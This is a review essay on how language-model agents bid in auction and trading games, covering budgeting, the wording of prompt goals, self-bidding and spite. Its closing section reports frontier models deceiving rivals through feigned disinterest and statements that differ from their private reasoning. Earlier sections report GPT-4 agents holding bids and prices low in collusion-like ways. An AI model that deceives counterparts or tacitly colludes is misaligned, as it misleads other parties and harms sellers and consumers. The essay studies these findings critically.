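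Keeping to a budget also requires predicting what is still to come, which no such check can do. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this outside auctions, with budgets for computation and for an agent's actions. At each step, an agent had to estimate the lowest and highest amount it would still need, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. The five frontier agents tested were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budgets on tasks likely to fail. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at these estimates (r ≈ 0.35). Five agents are a small sample, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a stronger model will automatically judge its budget better.

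### Spending more without scoring more

For a single card, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite offered on average two and a half times the value of a complete set. It spent 1,193 coins for every set it completed, compared with 600 to 750 for the best players. It spent much of its money on cards whose sets it never finished, and those cards score zero.

Müller and Müller conclude that spending efficiency is more closely associated with a high rank than the amount spent is. Part of this association results from how efficiency is measured, because points per coin is the final score divided by the coins spent. A player that scores more for the same spending will look more efficient, whatever the reason for its success.

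The average bids are better evidence because they don't include the score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 both bid low, at 0.36 and 0.31, but Gemini was the second-best model and Claude was next to last. TrackerAgent and DeepSeek v3.2 also bid at similar levels, 1.14 and 1.03, but TrackerAgent earned more than twice as many points per coin. So an agent's average bid was not enough to predict its result.

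An earlier workshop version of *Cattle Trade*, with six models and 33 games, instead linked success to "strategic commitment", meaning large offers in trades and frequent use of the right to buy. The right to buy still looks useful in the larger study. TrackerAgent used it in 34.4% of its decisions as auctioneer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 31.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 26.5%, compared with 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But GPT-5.4 Nano used it in 27.6% and did poorly, so using it often doesn't help unless the player chooses the right cards.

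A bid far above an animal's face value can also be correct. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash paid such a price to complete its fourth set and came out about 1,800 points ahead. A program that capped every bid at face value would have missed this purchase because the cap ignores the multiplier for completed sets.

### Saving for the end

The strongest players bid high, but mostly late in the game. Müller and Müller divide each game into phases by the number of donkeys drawn. Gemini 3 Flash's average bid rose from 0.26 times a set's value in the early phase to 2.49 times in the late phase. TrackerAgent's rose from 0.06 to 1.92, and SetRaceAgent's from 0.11 to 1.55. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2.07 early and 2.08 late.

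Late bidding makes sense under these rules. Early in the game, a player holding one pig can't know whether it will ever get the other three. Later it can see who owns which animals, and a fourth card lets a group that was worth nothing score points. The multiplier also makes each new set worth more to a player that already has several.

Bids also rise for a simpler reason, which is that players have more to spend towards the end. The last donkey brings each player more than half of the 850 coins they receive from donkeys, so a player's bids could rise without any planning. DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.4 Nano also increased their bids, to 1.65 and 2.09, and still scored badly. The flat bids of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are therefore clearer evidence of bad timing than the other models' rising bids are of good timing.

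Claude Haiku 4.5 may have had the opposite problem of bidding too cautiously. Müller and Müller describe some of the weaker models as too passive, and Haiku's average bids were the lowest of all ten players. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well with bids almost as low, so low bids alone don't show that Haiku was too cautious. Stronger evidence would be auctions that Haiku should have won but lost to low bids.

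### Raising one's own bid

In one auction, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else bid. The best players spent less than 850 coins on a complete set of four cards. Müller and Müller call this self-bidding, which they define as bidding again when no rival has bid since the player's own last bid.

The model seems to have mistaken its own standing bid for a competitor's. Three of the four models with the fewest points per coin, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, made this apparent mistake in about three-quarters of their bids, while the two best models made it much less often.

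The auction's stopping rule allows a leading bidder to keep bidding against itself. An auction with a standing bid ends only when all bidders, including the current leader, pass in the same round. If the leader bids again instead of passing, the program accepts the bid and opens a new round. In a normal ascending auction, the auctioneer would have closed the sale after the first unanswered bid.

The rule-based programs also raised without competition, EconomyAgent and TrackerAgent in about 60% of their bids and SetRaceAgent in 67%. Yet two of these three programs beat most of the models, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which finished ninth of ten, raised this way in only 9.1% of its bids. Müller and Müller warn that they can't tell a mistaken raise from a deliberate one, and that the rate measures a tendency to keep raising rather than to err. In their discussion, they still list self-bidding among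 the failures that never appear in the programs, but their table contradicts this.

The leading bidder can have a reason to raise its own bid. If the bid stands at 10, the auctioneer can keep a valuable card by paying the leader 10 coins, and a bid of 200 makes that much less attractive. Fear of being outbid is a weaker reason, because a leader that passes can still respond if a rival outbids it in that round. The auctioneer's right to buy might justify one or two jumps to a price the bidder would be happy either to pay or to receive, but it's hard to see how it could justify 49 small steps averaging about 17 coins each. That run does look like confusion, but it is a single case, and the 75% figure is a poor measure of how often DeepSeek v3.2 was confused.

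### Paying for future income

In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), players buy assets that produce goods in later turns, unlike the animal cards in Kuhhandel, which produce nothing. The game is based on the board game Sidereal Confluence. Each turn, players trade resources, run "converters" that turn some resources into others, and then bid for colonies and technologies. A player's holdings after the last turn determine its result.

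Players bid with a resource called Ships. Each player submits two sealed bids, one for colonies and one for technologies, which together can't exceed the player's Ships. The highest bidder in each group picks first, then the second-highest, and each pays its full bid. So a player that bids 7 Ships and picks a technology with a minimum price of 3 pays 4 extra for its place in the picking order.

Feng and colleagues estimate the worth of a player's position at turn t roughly as

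U = w · r + Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · (estimated yield per turn), summed from turn k = t to the last turn but one

Here r lists the player's resources, w gives the value of each, and γ discounts later income. Without the discount, a technology that yields 2 units a turn is worth 10 units with five turns left and 4 with two. Paying 6 units for it is therefore a good investment early in the game but a loss near the end. A bidder that knows the exact yield can still pay the wrong price if it ignores how many turns remain.

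According to Feng and colleagues, the models often failed to invest early. In their example game, a model conserved resources and kept its inventory balanced, and each decision looked reasonable on its own. But it bought too little productive capacity at the start and had few ways to turn resources into points at the end. It was too cautious, and the resources it saved became less useful as the turns passed. Feng and colleagues call this a major failure mode, but they support the claim with representative games and don't report how often it happened.

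The evidence that models misvalued goods comes from trades involving Ships, which have a listed value of about 1 each. GPT-4o-mini gave 3 units of Industry, worth 3, for one Ship and judged the deal highly favourable. Claude Opus 4 offered 2 units of Food, worth 2, for one Ship and advertised this as a fair trade. Both descriptions contradicted the value table the models had received.

Two of the other examples are weaker. DeepSeek v3.2 sold a Ship for 2 units of Culture and described this as excellent value. It was right by the listed values, since it gave up a value of 1 and received 2. Qwen-Plus asked for resources worth 5.5 in return for one Ship. Asking for that much may drive buyers away, but it isn't itself a loss.

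Treating the listed value as the correct price is also a problem in general. A Ship can win a technology that yields income for several turns, so it may be worth more than 1 just before an important auction. This is the same opportunity cost of money as λ in AucArena's budget problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Ships can matter strategically but argue that the models confused this role with the Ships' exchange value. To show that a buyer paid too much, one would need to know what it could have won with the extra Ship. Feng and colleagues say their examples illustrate the problem and don't measure how common it is.

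When copies of one model played each other, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, GPT-4o-mini earned much less, and the fairly recent GLM-4.7 was also weak. The tournament that mixed different models had only 20 games, too few to rank so many models reliably. The final result also depends on trading and production, so it doesn't measure how well any model bid.

### Saving up for water

In some games, players must buy the same necessity repeatedly. In the Water Allocation Challenge, the first test case in *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023), five residents of a town in drought bid for water over 20 days. GPT-4 played all five. Each had a fixed salary and a fixed need for water, from Alex with $70 a day and 8 units to Eric with $120 and 12 units.

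The residents together needed 50 units a day. They submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder got its full requirement at the price it had offered. Anything left went to the next bidder whose need it could cover. In the driest setting, the town had between 10 and 20 units a day, which on most days was enough for only one resident.

A resident starts with 8 health points and can have at most 10. Water adds 2 points. The first day without it takes away 1 point, the second in a row 2, the third 3, and so on. A resident that never gets water falls to 7, 5 and 2 points and dies on the fourth day. Water every second day is enough to stay healthy, but a resident that gets it only on days 3, 6, 9 and so on dies on day 17. Money is useful only for staying alive, and a resident that dies loses all its savings. Residents therefore have to save enough for the days when they must win, but not keep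 saving past those days.

Mao and colleagues ran 60 games, ten in each of six settings. In the driest setting without assigned personalities, Alex and Bob, who had the lowest salaries, each survived one game in ten. Prices there rose quickly, then fell after about day 10, when some residents had died and there was less competition. With more water, prices rose throughout the game. The residents together earned $485 a day and had nothing else to buy, so their savings grew and they bid more.

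On day 7 of the driest setting, 19 units of water were available, and the models playing the five residents bid $150, $200, $120, $180 and $300. Alex wrote that $150 gave it a better chance of winning while leaving money for later auctions. Eric, who was down to 1 health point, wrote that it needed water that day to avoid death, and won with $300. Bob, who had bid $200, died. Eric could have won with $201, but a resident about to die has little reason to save money, so overpaying by $99 was not a planning mistake.

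To judge the models' strategy, Mao and colleagues asked ten people to play the game, rate their own play and then rate records of GPT-4's play, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 averaged 3.88 for long-term planning and 3.42 for adaptability, while the players' ratings of themselves averaged 3.40 and 3.70. The players noted that GPT-4 tended to save money for later bids, while they had focused more on winning the current auction.

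These scores are weak evidence of good budgeting. People may judge their own play by a different standard, and individual ratings varied by about a point in either direction. The judges also rewarded saving, which helps only if the player spends the money in time.

In one of the judges' own games, the player with the $70 salary saved for too long. It bid $27 on the first day, when $41 would have won, and $67 of its $140 on the second, when $82 would have won. By the fourth day, it was close to death and bid $275 of its $280, and lost to another player's bid of $302. Its first two bids had prudently left money for later auctions, but the player died with $280 unspent.

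## Does it matter whether the prompt says to win or to earn?

A language model gets nothing out of a prize or a profit, so the researcher has to state the bidder's goal in the prompt. Four goals are easy to confuse: earn as much as possible, earn more than the other bidders, win this item, and win as many items as possible. An item won at a low price serves all four, because it brings a profit, a lead over the other bidders and one more item. But the goals call for different bids once the price approaches the item's value.

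### One bid under four goals

Suppose an item is worth $60 to a bidder. A rival has offered $58, and the next bid has to be $62. The bidder can make that bid or withdraw.

| Goal | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible | Withdraw | Winning at $62 loses $2, and withdrawing costs nothing. |
| Earn more than the others | Depends on the rival's value | If the item is worth $80 to the rival, withdrawing hands it a profit of $22. |
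| Win this item | Bid $62 | The item's value doesn't matter. The only limit is the bidder's money. |
| Win as many items as possible | Depends on later prices | If two later items will sell for $30 each, withdraw. If this is the last item, bid. |

Suppose the bidder's goal is to earn more than the others, and the item is worth w to the rival. If the rival gets the item for $58, it finishes w − $58 ahead. If the bidder takes the item for $62, it loses $2 and finishes $2 behind. Bidding $62 loses money, but it leaves a smaller gap whenever w is above $60.

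If the goal is only to finish first, earlier profits matter too. Suppose a bidder leads by $10 before this last item, and its rival values the item at $80. The bidder finishes $12 behind if it withdraws and $8 ahead if it wins at $62.

A bid of $62 is overbidding under all four goals, but only a bidder that should be maximizing its own profit is always wrong to make it. A researcher who hasn't seen the prompt can't tell whether the bid came from poor judgement or from following instructions well.

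### What the prompts ask for

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told the models in every experiment to maximize long-run profit, so the equilibrium bid is a fair benchmark.

AucArena's prompts set a different goal, the highest profit "compared to all other bidders". By the time a model bids, it has received this goal three times, in the system message, the planning instructions and the bidding instructions. Yet Chen and colleagues' formula for a bidder's profit does not include rivals' profits.

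The models may not have taken the comparison with other bidders into account. In one of the four explanations that Chen and colleagues print, GPT-3.5-Turbo restates its goal as "the highest profit at the end of the auction" and leaves out the rivals. GPT-4-Turbo calculates its own margin and the money it will have left. None of the four explanations mentions how much a rival would gain from the item. Four examples are too few to show how the models usually interpret the sentence, but they are consistent with a bidder trying only to earn a profit.

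The prompt for the bidding game in *LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven games for language models, combines the goals of winning and earning. Two models, each with a random private value for the item, bid in first-price auctions. The "primary objective" in the prompt is to win by submitting the highest bid. The prompt also includes a warning against paying too much, a requirement to bid below the item's value, and an explanation that the winner's reward is its value minus its bid. The score is the average reward, so a model that wins every auction at almost full value scores close to zero.

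Seven of the models each played 100 games against themselves. With two bidders, the equilibrium bid is half the item's value, and the models' median bids were on average 52% above that. For an item worth $60, this means bidding about $46 instead of $30. That is still below the item's value, so a win earns about $14.

Such bids lower a bidder's profit even against rivals that bid the same way. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100 and the rival bids 76% of its value, which is 52% more than half its value. A bidder with a value of $60 that also bids 76% wins 60% of the time and earns $8.64 on average. If it bids half its value, $30, it wins only 39% of the time but earns $11.84 on average.

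Chen, Hu and colleagues present this as a test of numerical reasoning, but the best bid depends on which goal the model pursues. A model that took the stated primary objective literally would bid just under $60, and one that cared only about the reward would bid $30. A bid of $46 is about halfway between. It could come from bad arithmetic or from trying to serve both goals, and since every model received the same wording, the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

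The clearest case is DeepSeek-67B, which gave up most of its profit, apparently to make sure of winning. Its reward was about a fifth of GPT-4's, so it failed by the test's scoring, but it may have followed the prompt's stated top priority. DeepSeek-7B, the only one of the seven models that did not tend to bid above equilibrium, earned even less, so bidding low did not guarantee a good score either.

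### Profit bidders against item bidders

Chen and colleagues tested two goals in the same auction. Two "profit bidders" tried to earn as much as possible, and two "item bidders" tried to win as many items as possible. The four agents included both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They competed for 20 items, each worth twice its starting price. Sixteen items started at $1,000 and four at $5,000. The researchers expected the profit bidders to go for the expensive items and the item bidders for the cheap ones.

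With $30,000 each, the bidders did divide the items in this way. With $10,000 each, the profit bidders competed more for cheap items, which gave the item bidders chances to buy the more profitable ones.

The profit bidders' behaviour at $10,000 may have been sensible. At starting prices, $10,000 buys either two expensive items or ten cheap ones, and the profit is $10,000 either way. A profit bidder with little money therefore has no reason to prefer expensive items unless they sell for a smaller multiple of their starting price. An item bidder has a strong reason to prefer cheap items, because it can buy ten instead of two. So the item bidders' purchases of expensive items are harder to explain by their goal, unless competition had already made the cheap ones too costly.

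Larger budgets make the two goals easier to tell apart. With $30,000, a bidder can afford all four expensive items at their starting prices and still have $10,000 left. The budget is then less of a limit, and a profit bidder gains up to $5,000 from an expensive item but at most $1,000 from a cheap one. An item bidder gains one item in either case and pays far less for a cheap one. It may pay more than $2,000 for a cheap item, by which point every profit bidder should have dropped out.

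This experiment gives some evidence that a stated goal changes what models buy, but it doesn't show by how much. Chen and colleagues report only a plot of the distribution of winning bids, not each group's profit or number of items. They print the prompts for the profit goal but not the sentence given to bidders who were told to win items. GPT-3.5-Turbo also withdrew often in AucArena's other auctions, so some of the difference between bidders could come from the model rather than the goal.

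### The same goal with a different hint

Bids can change a great deal even when the goal stays the same. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. The item had the same value for both bidders in every auction, but each bidder knew only its own value. After each auction, the loser learned the winning bid, and the winner learned how low it could have bid and still won. Each model also wrote plans and insights for its next bid, because its only other memory was a record of the last 100 auctions.

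In a single auction of this kind, the equilibrium is for both bidders to bid the full value and earn nothing. If the item is worth $60 and the rival bids $50, a bid of $50.01 wins and earns $9.99. The rival has the same reason to bid slightly higher, and this continues until no profit is left. Over 300 auctions, both bidders would earn more by keeping their bids low. If both always bid $40 and ties go to a random bidder, each earns $10 per auction on average.

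Fish and colleagues used two prompts, neither of which tells the model to win for the sake of winning. Both make it the "TOP PRIORITY" to maximize the user's profit in the long run, and both tell the model to explore many strategies, including risky or aggressive ones. They differ only in what the model should keep in mind while exploring, which is that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits (when you win)" in one prompt and that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction" in the other.

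The models played 12 series of auctions with each prompt. With the hint about lower payments, they often bid well below the item's value, and their average profit was 11.5% of that value. With the hint about winning, they bid about the full value and earned 0.6%.

For an item worth $60, these profits are $6.90 and $0.36. Fish and colleagues chart the bids but don't give average bids or revenue as numbers, though revenue can be roughly estimated from the profits. If these profits are averages per bidder, the two bidders together kept $13.80 of the $60 under the first hint and $0.72 under the second. The seller would then have received about $46 and $59.

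Both hints are true, and presumably neither was new information to GPT-4. Fish and colleagues tested a similar hint in a parallel experiment in which models set prices for competing firms. Only one of the two pricing prompts mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales, but when asked whether this was true, the models answered yes all 20 times under each prompt. The hint in the auction prompt probably worked similarly, by shifting the model's focus rather than giving it new information.

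A user who wants profit can safely tell an agent about the benefits of low bids only if the rival also bids low. In the pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues matched a firm whose prompt led to high prices against one whose prompt mentioned undercutting, and the second firm earned more. They did not run the corresponding match in auctions. A bidder that regularly offers $45 for a $60 item does well against a similar bidder but loses to one that offers $46.

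The pricing experiments also tested whether a model's written plan affects the prices it sets. Fish and colleagues went back to an early point in a finished run, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for a new price. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount.

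The researchers also erased the model's file of insights each time, which could have affected prices by itself. But they erased it in both versions, and prices moved in opposite directions, so the plan's content must have had some effect. This is stronger evidence than AucArena's correlations between priorities and bids, because the researchers changed the plan themselves. However, it concerns prices, and since the effect was 5%, the plan may leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

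In another pricing test, Fish and colleagues changed the goal but not the hints. They still asked the models for high profits across the whole run, but added that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". A firm that cares less about the future worries less about retaliation, so it has less reason to keep prices high. Yet the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

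The models may have ignored the new goal, but the result doesn't prove it, because the sentence doesn't specify how strongly to prefer early profit, and a very slight preference shouldn't change much. The models' plans did change, but in an unexpected direction. They were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as under the original wording. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning later profit made the models think more about the future, although the sentence was meant to make them value it less.

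All the auction data come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which Fish and colleagues ran in March 2024. In February 2026 they repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, and again found prices above the competitive level. They used only the prompt that had produced the highest prices before, so the new run doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to hints as GPT-4 was.

### Explaining how to bid

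Some changes of wording matter little. When Shah and colleagues wrote their prompts in other languages or changed the currency, the GPT-4 models they tested bid in much the same way. A bidder that understands the auction well should shade its bid by the same proportion in euros as in dollars.

Explanations of the auction had a much larger effect. Shah and colleagues tested three of them in second-price auctions, where the best bid is exactly the item's value to the bidder. One described the auction as a menu of outcomes and another as a rising clock, without changing the rules. The third took the model through what would happen if it raised or lowered its bid, the same reasoning that shows why a bidder with a value of $60 gains nothing from offering $70 or $50. All three brought bids closer to the item's value, and the third helped most.

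None of these explanations changed the goal of long-run profit. The improvement therefore suggests that the errors the models made without an explanation came at least partly from a poor understanding of the auction, and that a model can bid badly even when its prompt states the right goal.

Shah and colleagues also told the models, correctly, that the best strategy is to bid one's value, which improved the models' bids. The models played poorly when told falsely that the best strategy is to bid half of one's value.

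The prompt tells the model to maximize profit, but a model can't do that and also follow the false advice. The models saw their results after each auction and could revise their approach over 15 rounds. According to Shah and colleagues, the models kept trying new strategies once they had worked out that the advice was bad. So the advice did harm, but it didn't completely replace the profit goal.

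When Shah and colleagues reminded the model that its goal was to maximize profit, bids also moved closer to the theory, and the item went more often to the bidder who valued it most. This suggests that stating a goal once may not be enough to keep a model focused on it. The result doesn't show what the same model would do with a different goal, because the reminder only repeated an existing instruction.

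### Telling bidders to keep their bids low

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, went further and put a strategy for cooperation into the prompt. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource. Each agent receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays its bid, so nobody wins or loses outright as in an ordinary auction. If agent i bids x, the others together bid X, and the whole resource is worth V to agent i, its profit is

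V · x/(x + X) − x

If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, then in equilibrium both bid 0.5, get half the resource and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but earns 0.9. The low bids are hard to sustain because each agent can gain by bidding more. The best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns about 1.21 and reduces the other agent's earnings to about 0.35.

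Yao and colleagues compared several instructions. When the prompt told agents to maximize profit in the current round only, they moved towards the equilibrium. When it told them to maximize total profit over all rounds, they recognized that the game would repeat but changed their bids slowly and explored little. When it gave no time horizon, their behaviour was unstable and depended heavily on the model.

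The cooperation prompt kept the goal of maximizing total profit and added an explanation that if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, the shares stay the same and costs fall. It also included instructions to establish a "low-bid cooperation state", signal this with a low bid, match the opponent's low bids, and punish exploitation with a high bid. In three successive trials of ten rounds, pairs of agents lowered their bids and came close to the maximum total profit.

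These trials show that the agents could carry out a cooperative strategy that the prompt gave them, which is a narrower finding than Yao and colleagues' conclusion that language-model agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity. One agent even repeated the prompt's heading in its written reasoning, noting that the "Key Insight" for collaboration was working. Carrying out the strategy still took some skill. After bidding 0.1 against its opponent's 0.2, that agent correctly worked out that it had earned 0.566, more than the 0.5 it had earned before, and kept its bid low.

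With more than two agents, the strategy brought them close to the best joint result when each could see every other agent's bid, but not when they saw only the total. An agent that sees only the total can't tell who has departed from the strategy, so an instruction to punish is hard to follow.

The low bids in Fish and colleagues' auctions are better evidence that models can restrain their bidding without instructions to cooperate. The prompts didn't mention cooperation, signals or punishment. However, the hint about lower payments encouraged low bids, and the restraint almost disappeared with the other hint.

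### Obedience or instability?

When a language model's bids change because the prompt sets a new goal, it may just be following instructions. A human buyer would pay more for a painting if told to get it at any price than if told to find a bargain, and nobody would call him inconsistent. Yao and colleagues' agents were right to bid differently when told to care only about the current round.

Instability is a change in bids that nothing in the prompt justifies. The clearest sign would be different bids under two sentences that mean the same thing. Fish and colleagues' hints are a borderline case. Both hints were true and the goal was the same, so a bidder that reasoned well from the goal should have bid about the same with either. But a model trained to be helpful could take the hint that high bids win more often as a request to win more.

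Keeping the same bid when the goal changes can also be a fault. A bidder that offers $45 for a $60 item under every goal is stable, but it doesn't respond to what its user wants.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling a model to win rather than to earn. AucArena's comparison comes closest, but its profit bidders and item bidders competed with each other, so each group's purchases depended partly on the other's bids. In Fish and colleagues' auctions, both bidders always received the same hint, so a model that bid the full value may have been responding to its own prompt or to a rival whose prompt had the same effect.

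A cleaner experiment would replace the rivals with rule-based bidders and change one sentence in the model's prompt. Suppose a model that values the item at $60 and has $100 to spend enters a first-price auction against two programs. Each program's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, and each bids two-thirds of its value. The best bid depends on the goal as follows.

- **Earn as much as possible.** The best bid is $40, the equilibrium bid for three bidders.
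- **Earn as much as possible compared with the others.** If this means maximizing the model's own profit minus the rivals' profits, the best bid is $60. It earns the model nothing, but it keeps the item from many rivals that would have made a profit.
- **Win this item.** The programs never bid more than $66.67, so a bid of $67 is certain to win. It also loses $7.

The goal of winning as many items as possible would need a series of auctions with a budget, because when only one item is for sale, it is the same as the goal of winning that item.

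Every prompt should state the rules, values and payments identically, repeat the goal the same number of times, and give no hints about whether to bid high or low. Each goal also needs several wordings with the same meaning. If bids average close to $40, $60 and $67 for three different goals and barely differ between wordings of the same goal, the model is following instructions. If two requests for the highest profit produce bids of $40 and $55, its behaviour is unstable. If it bids about $45 whatever the goal, the instruction has little influence.

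Researchers would need to run this experiment on current reasoning models, because most of the auction evidence on wording comes from versions of GPT-4. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400, and using rule-based rivals would reduce the cost because only one bidder in three would need a language model.

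## Do language models bid to harm their rivals?

A bidder that cares only about its own profit has no reason to mind what its rivals earn. A spiteful bidder does mind, and economists describe it by subtracting part of the rival's profit from the bidder's own:

U = own profit − a × rival's profit, with a > 0

The weight a measures how much the bidder would pay to hurt the rival. At a = 0.5, the bidder would give up as much as 50 cents to cost the rival a dollar. Papers scale this weight differently. In *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014), it runs from 0 for a selfish bidder to 1 for one that only wants to reduce the others' profits. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) reverses the scale, so 1 means a selfish bidder.

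### When hurting a rival is cheap

In a second-price auction, a bidder can spite a rival without spending anything, because the highest losing bid sets the price. Suppose an item is worth $40 to a bidder and $60 to its only rival, which bids its full value. If the bidder also bids its value, it loses, and the rival pays $40 and gains $20. If it bids $55, it still loses and pays nothing, but the rival pays $15 more and gains only $5.

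Overbidding is risky because the bidder doesn't know the rival's value. If the item is worth only $45 to the rival, a bid of $55 wins, and the bidder pays $45 for something worth $40 to it. The bidder loses $5, and the rival misses a gain of $5. A bidder with a = 0.5 would regret this, because hurting the rival by $5 was worth only $2.50 to it.

How far above its value a spiteful bidder should go depends on how likely it is to win by accident. For two equally spiteful bidders whose private values are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, the equilibrium bid is

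b = v + (a/(1 + 2a)) · (100 − v)

With a = 0.5, each bidder adds a quarter of the distance between its value and $100. A bidder with a value of $40 adds $15, which gives the bid of $55, while one with a value of $90 adds only $2.50. A bidder with a low value will probably lose anyway, so it can push up the price with little risk of having to pay it. Spiteful bidders should therefore overbid most when their values are low.

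In a first-price auction, a losing bid doesn't change what the winner pays, so a spiteful bidder can hurt its rival only by winning. With a = 0.5, the equilibrium bid rises from half the bidder's value to 60% of it. The seller then receives $40 on average, compared with $50 in the second-price auction and about $33 in either format without spite. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012) reports a proof by Brandt and colleagues that second-price auctions bring in more than first-price auctions whenever bidders are neither completely selfish nor completely spiteful.

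In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) list Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) among the first to work out equilibrium bids for spiteful bidders, who bid more aggressively than selfish ones. Aradhye and colleagues study a milder spite, in which a bidder maximizes its own profit and hurts others only when doing so doesn't reduce that profit. Even this disrupts a second-price auction. They prove that bidding one's true value remains both safe and optimal only if the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order and offers each a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price. Under any other rule, a losing bidder could sometimes affect what the winner pays.

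Their real examples come from auctions of radio frequencies. In Israel in 2020, the phone company Cellcom paid 30% more than its competitor Pelephone for an inferior bundle, and its chief executive complained that the others "chose to hurt us". In Switzerland in 2012, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom, also for an inferior bundle. But phone companies keep competing for customers after the auction, and one that has overspent may be weaker, so raising its price may have been a good investment for its rivals.

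Laboratory volunteers usually have no such later market to consider. Aradhye and colleagues cite experiments by Cooper and Fang (2008) and by Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in which people tended to overbid when they thought an opponent valued the item much more than they did. This is when a spiteful bidder should overbid, because it is unlikely to win by accident. But a careless overbid also costs least then, so some of these people may have been inattentive rather than spiteful.

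Overbidding alone is weaker evidence, since it is common among people and has several possible causes. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), an experiment with second-price auctions, the overbidding rates were 17%, 29% and 29% in three versions with a high entry cost.

### When hurting a rival pays

A bidder may also hurt a rival purely for its own profit. Suppose two bidders have $100 each and compete in ascending auctions, first for a lamp and then for a rug, each worth $100 to both of them.

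| Who buys the lamp | Who buys the rug | Bidder's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, for $20 | Bidder, for about $81 | $19 | $80 |
| Rival, for $90 | Bidder, for about $11 | $89 | $10 |
| Bidder, for $90 | Rival, for about $11 | $10 | $89 |

The bidder pushes the price of the lamp from $20 to $90, which leaves its rival with only $10, and then gets the rug for about $11. This tactic, called budget draining, costs the rival $70 but also earns the bidder $70, so a bidder with no spite would use it.

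The risk, shown in the last row of the table, is that the rival drops out too early and the bidder drains its own budget on an expensive lamp. A rival that looked ahead would drop out at about $50, because above that price it would earn more by waiting for the rug, so driving the price to $90 works only against a rival that ignores the later sale.

A bidder can also protect itself by pacing its spending. *Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) analyses a long series of auctions against an opponent that either wins at the lowest possible price or loses while making the other side pay as much as possible. A bidder that follows a simple pacing rule still wins nearly its fair share. With equal budgets, it wins at least 4,700 of 10,000 auctions.

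Sellers can also profit from hurting their rivals. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a language-model seller earned more against learning algorithms by undercutting their prices.

A model can also bid to harm its rivals because it is following its prompt. In AucArena, for example, the goal is to earn more than the other bidders, which can make harming them the right choice. With one rival, maximizing the difference between the two profits is the same as setting a = 1, and the equilibrium formula then gives a bid of $60 for an item worth $40.

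Assigned personalities have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), models divided money between themselves and another player. Those assigned an inequality-averse personality generally chose the division with the smallest gap between the players, and those assigned a self-interested one took the most for themselves. DeepSeek and Llama-3-70B did not follow this pattern in a game where the inequality-averse choice was also the spiteful one.

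### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a model bids out of spite can be weak, moderate or strong.

- **Weak: competitive or hostile words.** A model writes that it wants to beat a rival or make it pay. It may not act on those words, or its prompt may have invited them.
- **Moderate: bids that hurt a rival.** The bids raise the price a rival pays or take away an item it wanted. Ordinary competition does both, so researchers need some sign that the bidder had no interest in the item itself.
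- **Strong: harm at the bidder's own cost, with no later gain.** Researchers also have to rule out an instruction to finish ahead and a simple mistake.

The bidders in AucArena use competitive language but show little other sign of trying to harm their rivals. In one logged case, GPT-4 opened at $1,050 on an item with a starting price of $1,000, writing that a bid might deter "aggressive bids on later items". The remark is about rivals, but the bid's purpose was to make later purchases cheaper.

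Based on individual cases, Chen and colleagues criticise GPT-4-Turbo for not draining its opponents' budgets. They treat harming rivals as a skill, which makes sense in a game with fixed budgets. Their criticism implies that they saw little budget draining by this model, let alone spite.

Budget draining would be hard to recognize from AucArena's bids alone, because a small raise looks the same whether the bidder is trying to win the item or only to make it expensive. The models' priority scores could help separate the two. If a model gives an item the lowest priority, keeps raising the price anyway and then drops out shortly before its rival's limit, it is probably draining the rival's budget. Chen and colleagues didn't use the scores this way.

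Mistral-7b's purchases come closer to strong evidence of bidding to harm rivals, because the model took a loss on the items and its rivals went without them. But a model that misjudged when to stop bidding would have made the same purchases.

### Deception in art auctions

*Do Language Models Deceive?*, a 2026 study in which several frontier models bid for art, reports deception in 44% of competitive interactions, although nobody had told the models to deceive. Their tactics included feigned disinterest and strategic misdirection, and their public statements differed from their private reasoning.

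The 44% figure comes from the models' own labels, so it measures how often they described their tactics as deceptive, not how they bid. A model that has to classify its own tactics may label ordinary secrecy as deception. Bidders in most auctions have good reason to keep their plans private, even when they mean their rivals no harm.

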